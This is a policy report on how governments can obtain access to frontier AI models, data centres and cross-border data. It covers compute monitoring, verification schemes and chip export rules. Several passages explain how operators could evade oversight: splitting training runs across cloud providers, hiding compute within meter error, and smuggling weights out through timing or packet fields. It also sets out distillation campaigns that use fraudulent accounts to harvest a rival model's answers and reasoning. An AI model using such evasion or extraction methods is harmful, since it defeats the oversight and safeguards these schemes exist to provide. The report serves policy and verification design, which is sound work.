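Even developers that dislike a duty to open their models to the state have a reason to accept one. Under a voluntary framework, a company that gives the government a month to test a model before release falls a month behind any rival that does not. A duty on every developer removes that disadvantage, at least among American companies. But it would also delay the release of harmless models, and the burden would be heaviest for small developers, who have fewer staff to supervise testers.

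### What compulsion and cooperation have obtained

So far governments have learned more about the models themselves through cooperation than through compulsion. CAISI's evaluations have included unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American institutes attack their safeguards. Even in the EU, Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, before the Commission's powers began.

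In its first four months, the Commission's compulsory power produced written answers and reached companies across the US, Europe and Asia, including many that had avoided informal talks. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, but four months is a short time by its own standards. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, and that none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

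The record of cooperation also has a selection effect, because it comes from companies that wanted to cooperate, on questions they were willing to have answered. It is weak evidence of what a government would get from a company with something to hide, which is the case compulsion is meant for. The Hugging Face affair is the closest thing to a test. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, the AI Office found them inadequate, and it then had a legal basis for asking again.

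Compulsion can also make answers worse. Mondaq advises companies to check their replies thoroughly before sending them, because mistakes can lead to fines. That makes answers more accurate, but it also puts lawyers between officials and engineers. METR's investigators, who had no power to compel answers, could question OpenAI's researchers directly. It is probably best for officials to ask informally in most cases and to be able to compel an answer when they doubt what they hear, which is roughly the policy the Commission describes.

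### Whether American access is voluntary

The US arrangement is legally voluntary. No law obliges a developer to sign with CAISI or to submit a model under the order, and Section 3 states that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval.

That limit applies only to Section 3, so the government keeps its other powers, including the export controls that Trump's administration used against Anthropic in June. US agencies can also compel documents under laws that do not mention AI. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. American officials can therefore demand much the same documents as the AI Office, but they have no general power to demand the model.

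Developers know all this when they decide whether to offer a model for review, and may well think it unwise to refuse. There is no public evidence that officials have threatened a company to obtain access, and companies have other reasons to agree, such as free testing by experts with classified knowledge. But volunteering does not offer much protection. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the US government for almost two years when the export order arrived. A law such as S.5061 would take away developers' right to refuse, but they would at least know in advance what the government could ask for and when.

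## Access to data centres and computing clusters

So far governments have mostly sought access to models. The European Commission can also request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model it is evaluating, but it has to know that the model exists. A government that monitored computing clusters might notice a large training run in progress, even if the developer had not disclosed it.

### Why governments look at the machines

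Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that use a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can spot the buildings, governments can restrict who gets chips through export controls or licences, and a rule can state a limit as a number of operations. The supply chain is also narrow. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made the more advanced kinds of chip.

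Few sites are large enough to train a frontier model. In 2024, US officials proposed to count a cluster (a group of linked machines) as large if it could do more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 50,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's estimates for one Chinese site imply that such a cluster costs about $4 billion.

Chips can be counted only if someone tracks them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

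A bigger difficulty, which also affects the EU's threshold, is that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The most advanced models still require enormous sites, because the computation used to train them has doubled about every six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting a threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than the previous best.

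If the computation needed for a particular ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a site one-eighth the size could train it in the same time. By overseeing the largest sites, a government can therefore see where a dangerous ability is likely to appear first and have some time before smaller sites can reproduce it, but it cannot keep the ability confined to the largest sites.

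### What satellites showed at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn about a site without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images to follow the construction, which began with land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025, because moving fans on its cooling towers had left coloured streaks in the images. For another building, they also considered the cars parked in front.

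Epoch AI estimated the site's power from the number and size of its cooling towers. It then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the site probably held and how many that much power could run. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.

Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, and use 170 megawatts. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest on that measure. Amazon's site in Indiana can supply more power than Colossus 2. Epoch AI also checked its cooling model against other equipment. The model gave 286 megawatts for all four densely cooled buildings, one of which was not yet running. The substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230.

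The analysts could not see what the chips were computing, or whether Huawei had linked the buildings closely enough to train a single model across them. Often they do not know who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger campus in Inner Mongolia, with computing power equal to about 123,000 H100s, and identifies ByteDance only as "possibly" owning and using the chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment can go wrong. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for its size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a possible range of 30% to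 79%.

Huawei had also announced Horinger publicly, so the estimate is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site, but weak evidence that they could find one a government wanted to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one check among several in any future AI agreement, which seems right.

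### Reports from the owner

The simplest form of access is requiring owners to report what they have and what they are doing with it. The most detailed attempt came from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which in September 2024, after a pilot survey, proposed requiring regular reports from the leading AI developers and cloud companies. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) presented this as an extension of the bureau's existing surveys of industries important to defence.

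The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have applied to anyone in the United States, and to American companies' foreign branches. It would have covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and links of more than 300 gigabits a second between their machines. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on which the proposal relied, had set the link threshold at 100 gigabits a second.

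Companies would have had to report every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and include anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, who held the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

A training run can outpace this timetable. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below the maximum because they spend much of their time moving data. At 35% use, the run would take about 33 days. Colossus 2, with about 14 times Horinger's capacity, would need only about 35 hours if the whole site worked on one run.

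Suppose a company decided on 16 April, the day after a report was due, to start a training run immediately on a cluster at the threshold. At 35% use, the run would finish on 19 May, 57 days before the next report was due. If the company had already planned the run, as is likely for a project this expensive, it would have had to include it in the April report, which covers the next six months. Even then, BIS could receive the details too late. If the company had reported the run on 15 April and BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, 12 days after training ended.

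A shorter interval would help, and so would a duty to report before a run starts. Timing matters much less for clusters, because a large data centre takes months or years to build.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce never finalised the proposed rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that same month, attached security and reporting conditions to exports of AI chips, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with its scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

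### What Senator Warner's package would add

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a package of AI bills on 21 July 2026. It includes the Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, and the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054). The second bill would cover every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it does AI work, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

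At least 180 days before opening a new site, its owner would have to send the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency estimates of the site's water use, electricity use, backup power and distance from neighbouring property. Owners of existing sites would report within 180 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The agencies would publish the annual reports. A company that negligently failed to report could pay up to $50,000 a day, and one that did so knowingly up to $100,000 a day. The bill would also cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented disclosure, including clauses in contracts with utilities and landlords.

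The tax part of the bill applies only to AI data centres. Their owners would lose a fast tax write-off, known as bonus depreciation, unless the building met a high environmental standard. A building would count as an AI data centre if at least 20% of it was used for AI and it held at least one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The bill gives no method for measuring the 20%.

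The disclosures would be useful for AI oversight, although they do not cover training runs, customers or models. They include electricity use and backup capacity, which Epoch AI has to estimate from photographs and permits. The 25-megawatt threshold is also low enough to cover any site with a cluster above BIS's 2024 threshold. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 25 megawatts supports about 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second, a quarter of the BIS threshold. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, which would raise the figure to about 6 × 10^19, still below the BIS threshold.

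The bill does not name a federal regulator to collect the fines, although states could choose to enforce it. King & Spalding thought the package was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

Malaysia may get reports on the chips themselves sooner. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import figures are more useful, since officials could compare them with exporters' records to look for missing chips.

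### Customer checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which can therefore see some of what they do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use these companies much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would check who their customers are, keep records of use, verify some of what customers declare and, in some cases, refuse service.

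Cloud companies already have much of the information because they need it to bill customers. Their billing records probably show how much computing a customer used and whether it was for training a model or running one. The records do not show what data the developer used for training or whether it ran a particular safety test, and the cloud company could not learn either without looking at the customer's code and data.

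Distinguishing AI training from other computing work appears feasible when the customer cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work, the ones a regulator would most want to identify.

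A cloud company could also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and alert the government when it passed 10 million. An H100 at 35% use performs about 2.5 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 40 million chip-hours. But a customer could spread the run evenly over five cloud companies, using only 8 million chip-hours at each, without triggering an alert. The check works only if somebody adds up the totals across companies, and customers can also move to a country that does not require it.

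Developers that own their data centres have no outside supplier to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal supplier, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, so its reports would be only as trustworthy as its other statements.

Executive Order 14110 directed American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. After the order was revoked, customer checks returned through export controls. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for some chip exports to China. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter's application must list remote users linked to China and seven other places. Another rule, in force since 19 November, mainly concerns Chinese companies that remotely use chips located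 abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters under this rule to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and treats a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign.

The November rule applies once a data centre provides a restricted company with computing power equal to about 750 H100s. This is roughly one sixty-seventh of the 2024 cluster threshold, so the rule would reveal far smaller customers. However, the checks cover only who owns the customer, so an American or European developer could train an extremely dangerous model at such a site without triggering them.

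### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could start work with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they would visit a country's declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives physical inspection its highest grade for feasibility.

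Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for covert data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a covert data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, which makes each site less important.

Counting the chips gives an upper limit on what a site can do. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, for example, would need about five and a half months at 35% use to complete 10^26 operations. An inspector cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Annual visits would also be too infrequent, because a site at the 2024 threshold could complete a run and delete the evidence in little more than a month.

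More ambitious inspections would include visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that these methods are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. It compares physical inspection with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines visits with material accounts, remote cameras and environmental samples. The comparison is helpful on procedure, but computing power has far more uses than enriched uranium, so a chip count reveals much less about intentions.

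### The six layers

To know what a data centre's machines have computed, a government needs proof from the machines or the people who run them. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to examine how rival states could obtain that proof.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The inspecting state must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent ways to gather the evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each complete layer could do all four tasks, so a cheat would have to defeat every layer.

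| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
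| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Needs new sensors and separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, private channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well people can lie |
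| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer relies on compute accounting. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running for 30 days, for example, provides 36 million chip-hours. The operator declares the work it ran, and a trusted cluster repeats random parts of that work to confirm that it used as much computing as claimed. If the declared work accounts for all the power use that the meters recorded, little capacity is left for a secret run.

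In practice the meters and estimates will be slightly wrong. An error of 5% would leave 1.8 million chip-hours a month unexplained. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 40 million chip-hours, so one cluster could hide it over about 22 months, and 22 such clusters together could hide it in a month. Accounting is therefore more convincing for a single site than for a large country.

The personnel layers could begin almost at once, but nobody knows how well they would work. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues say they found a plausible workaround for every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but engineers have not built or tried to attack most of the designs.

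### Twenty hardware methods and their grades

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari's review from April 2026) sorts 20 methods into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and grades each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari based the grades on published evidence and, where sources disagreed, used the more cautious one.

Most methods with the top grade are administrative, such as cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, physical inspection and export controls. The near-term group includes customer checks, chip registries and software that shows roughly where a chip is. For the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A network of several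 dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Methods for showing what a chip has computed need more research. One is a meter on the chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough for governments to depend on. Even if work began now, that would not happen until the early 2030s.

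In proof of training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used. A verifier picks one stretch of training at random, repeats it from the saved copy at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy at its end. The verifier needs a cluster that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet produced a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

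A third method is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs a task and signs a statement about what it ran. On current chips it does not work across several processors, so it could confirm a small test but not a frontier training run that uses thousands of them. The lowest-rated scheme, classed as speculative, would allow a large run to start only after several governments had signed it cryptographically.

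Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty between rivals would need most are also the least mature. Time is also limited, because these methods depend on a few companies making nearly all the chips, and that may not last. Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the IAEA's methods for nuclear material, so there is no need to wait for tamper-proof hardware. Requiring that tampering leave evidence seems a sensible standard for a treaty, where the aim is to detect cheating in time to respond.

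### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the wires that connect a data centre with the outside world, without changing the chips.

A device on each wire calculates a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies the data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the data from its hash. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The data centre's operator keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

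Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a separate secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether the declared model produced it. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

An operator might smuggle out information that a hash would not reveal, for example through tiny variations in timing or unused fields in the labels attached to each packet of data. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so neither can choose them. It also splits the light in the optical fibre so that the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors. The two sides never have to trust the same processor, because a hostile state could hide a flaw in a chip during manufacture.

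Random checks can be an efficient way to find false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% of the records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic there is. But an operator may need to hide only a fixed amount of data, which becomes a smaller share of the traffic when spread over a longer period. For example, the weights of a secret model might fill one terabyte, about 0.09% of a day's traffic on a 100-gigabit link running at full capacity. If the operator smuggled them out in one day, 3,200 checks would probably catch it. If the operator took 30 days, 3,200 checks spread over that period would have only about a 9% chance. To restore the original chance, inspectors would need to make 3,200 checks every day.

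The scheme aims to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building over the network, but it does not stop the run itself, and a state could still use the secret model inside the building. It also needs guards or cameras to prevent someone from walking out with a disk. Cankaya and colleagues leave the repetition of the computations to other researchers, and AI models do not always give exactly the same output twice, which gives a cheat some room to hide information. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so a government could afford to find out fairly soon whether the idea works.

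### Trade secrets, military sites and scattered training

Companies' worries about trade secrets and theft apply to data centres too, and again the risk depends on the kind of access. Reporting a cluster's size reveals little, and cloud companies already keep billing records. Taps that copy the data passing between chips are a greater risk because they could expose a model's inner workings. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large computing use and have both sides vet the devices. They also warn that verification can concentrate power, particularly if the same device can shut down a data centre, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

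A government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that its armed forces use, and may keep its own civilian regulator out too. If other states knew how many chips had gone to closed sites, they could still calculate the largest model those sites could train in a given time. Location checks could show roughly where the chips were without revealing anything else. But the count would miss smuggled chips, and the uncertainty over China's supply is already large. An agreement that exempted military sites entirely would leave out some of the places rivals worry about most.

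The growth of distributed training, in which several sites train one model together, weakens every monitoring method that looks at a single building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far from the frontier, as Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has about 40 times as many weights. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that inspectors facing a determined state may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

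The 2024 BIS proposal would have dealt with part of this problem. Two sites with a slow link between them might each have stayed below the cluster threshold, but the company would still have had to report any training run that passed 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. This is a good reason to have both thresholds. But a dishonest company could choose not to report the run, and officials would then have to detect it from customer records or chip counts.

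Rules about training may not address the danger if it comes from running a model, which specialists call inference. More computing time can make a model such as OpenAI's o1 more capable after training, and a company running a million copies of a hacking model needs a great many chips but no new training run. A threshold for cluster size covers both training and inference because it is based on what the machines could do. Customer records can also show the amount of inference, but not whether a million copies are writing emails or attacking hospitals. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre and watching how people use the model there, but the company would have to keep logs of its customers' requests and let someone examine them.

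## Data and model outputs that cross borders

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns little about what its customers send in and out over the network. Suppose a Chinese developer rents American chips in Malaysia. It sends training data there from Shanghai, copies the trained model's weights back, and later sends the model's answers to customers in Brazil. Computing power, training data, weights and answers all cross borders in this example, and no single government can see or stop all four.

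| What crosses the border | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company that sends it, and its government if the company has to file | The sending state, by refusing permission |
| Model weights | Usually only the sender and the receiver | The sending state, until someone publishes them |
| Answers to users | The developer, through its logs | The developer's state, through the developer; the user's state, by blocking the service |
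| Rented computing power | The data centre's operator | The host state; the United States, if its export law covers the chips |

### Training data

China requires some companies to pass a security assessment before they send data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, introduced the procedure in September 2022 and relaxed it in March 2024. Any company that wants to export "important data", broadly data whose leak could harm national security or the economy, must file for an assessment. Operators of critical infrastructure must also file if they export personal information, with some exemptions. Under the 2024 thresholds, other companies must file once they have exported the personal information of more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information, such as health records, on more than 10,000.

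The company first assesses the risk itself. It considers why it needs to send the data, how much there is, how sensitive it is and how well the recipient will protect it. It files the result through the provincial office, and the CAC decides, also taking into account the laws of the recipient's country. The review should take 45 working days from acceptance, though the CAC can extend it. Approval lasts three years, but the company must file again if the purpose or the recipient's circumstances change materially.

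The Chinese developer in Malaysia would have to check these thresholds before sending its data. American chip controls have therefore made some Chinese training subject to a procedure that the Chinese government controls.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, does not require companies to make routine filings. The department judged the risks once, when it wrote the rule, and set a threshold for each kind of data. The rule applies, for example, to genomic data on more than 100 Americans in any 12 months, health or financial data on more than 10,000, and ordinary identifiers on more than 100,000. It applies even if the company has encrypted the data or removed the names.

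An American company must work out for itself whether a deal would give such data to China, Russia or another "country of concern", or to people and companies tied to one. It may not sell the data to them. It may hire them as suppliers or employees with access to most kinds of the data if the company meets federal security requirements. A company that wants an exception applies to the department for a licence.

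The Chinese regulator can consider the particular recipient, but this delays transfers by weeks. The American rule is faster, but officials may learn of a bad transfer only afterwards. Neither procedure includes an assessment of what a model trained on the data could do. For example, the Justice Department's rule would not restrict virus genomes, because they contain no personal information, although they could help train a dangerous biological model.

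The American rule recognises that a model can leak its training data. In one of its examples, a chatbot trained on Americans' health records can reproduce them when a user asks in the right way. If a company knowingly sells covered customers access to such a chatbot, the rule treats this as selling them the records.

### Weights

A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes. A ten-gigabit connection could send it abroad in about 11 minutes, and encryption would make it look like any other traffic. A government has little chance of spotting the file at the border, so it has to control the sender.

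In January 2025 the United States created an export-control category for the weights of some advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. According to Holland & Knight, when BIS rescinded the rule, it removed the category and a provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad. BIS can still impose controls by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS's June letter to Anthropic applied to the models themselves, which was new, and also treated serving a model to a foreigner as an export.

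Once a developer has published the weights, the receiving state can regulate only the people who use them. Singh (2026) reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban could keep such a model out of American banks and cloud services, but not off people's own computers.

### A report emailed to Paris

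Most states that receive answers from foreign models regulate the local user. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions targeted uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so authorities usually cannot act until harm has occurred.

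The EU AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Under Article 2(1)(c), providers and professional users of these systems outside the EU are covered "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe a European company that hires a foreign firm to run a system and send back the results. Without Article 2(1)(c), the company could avoid the Act this way.

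Suppose a consultant in Singapore writes a report using an AI system that is not on sale in Europe, and emails the report to a client in Paris. If the client relies on it, the system's output is used in the Union, and on a literal reading the Act covers both the consultant and the system's maker. Their duties depend on the report's subject. They have very few if it surveys the wine market, but if it ranks candidates for a job in Paris, the system is high-risk, and from December 2027 the maker will need, among other things, risk management and technical documentation.

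If the consultant wrote the report for a client in Singapore, who then forwarded it to Paris without asking, the recitals suggest that neither the consultant nor the maker would be responsible, because they refer to output that is "intended to be used in the Union". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the law's text, so the point remains arguable. The maker of a general writing tool has a particularly strong objection to being held responsible, since it cannot know where its customers send their documents.

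Article 2(1)(c) also refers to systems, not models. If the developer of the underlying model does not offer it in the EU, the emailed report would not by itself give the AI Office the right to evaluate that model. French officials would not see the email. They would probably learn of it from a rejected candidate and then question the employer in Paris, so in practice the provision depends on there being someone in the EU whom officials can compel to answer.

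### Computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

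The BIS rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will give certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100s. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres count as one if they share work and copy data between them as a single whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. A licence is also required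 if a non-Chinese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a Malaysian data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, the operator must apply for a licence at that point.

BIS decides applications case by case, and a narrow exclusion covers some commercial recommendation systems that do not generate content, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers need a licence by 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad, a Chinese law firm, warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that applying by then is not enough. The firm also finds it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. If two Chinese companies each rented the equivalent of 400 H100s in one building, the operator would need a licence only if the limit applied to their combined use.

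The legal basis for the rule is open to challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these services, so operators that relied on the earlier advice could face penalties for past contracts.

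Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is among the companies most exposed to the rule. Before the rule, it was in talks with at least one European data centre to rent 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, mainly to run models for users, according to a CNBC report described in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would be more than ten times the new limit, so the operator would now need a licence.

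A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year (Lin 2026, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). This forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, though BIS may grant some licences. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was already behind schedule with its next model, and a source said the rule could delay it until 2027.

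Chinese companies are looking for ways round the American rule. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are exploring access to American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If it succeeds, the rule will have less effect, because BIS cannot enforce it through Huawei chips located in China.

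### How harmless answers carry an ability abroad

A company can acquire some of a foreign model's abilities without its weights or chips through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Someone copying a rival's model opens accounts, often through resellers that hide where the requests come from. They send the rival's model, called the teacher, many questions on the abilities they want, such as fixing software, and try to get its reasoning as well as its answers. They then discard the poor answers and train their own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. They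 then test the student and ask the teacher more questions about whatever the student still does badly.

A single answer barely changes the student, but many together show it how the teacher works. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary hacking model, starts with the login code in 70% of its security reviews. One review reveals only one choice, but from 10,000 reviews a student can learn that rate to within about half a percentage point. It can learn Heron's later choices in the same way. Even if each review is suitable for a university course, together they could teach the student much of Heron's skill at finding weaknesses, without necessarily teaching it when to refuse.

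In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

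Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. However, the advisory carelessly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025.

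The number of exchanges also reflects how hard a company tried to copy a model, not how much ability it gained. Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks measures against distillation will mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips will affect the large pre-training runs behind new ones. Distillation still requires a capable student model, and training one from scratch takes a great deal of computing power.

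### Defences against distillation

The three agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Under the last measure, an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would receive worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous for a hospital or an engineering firm.

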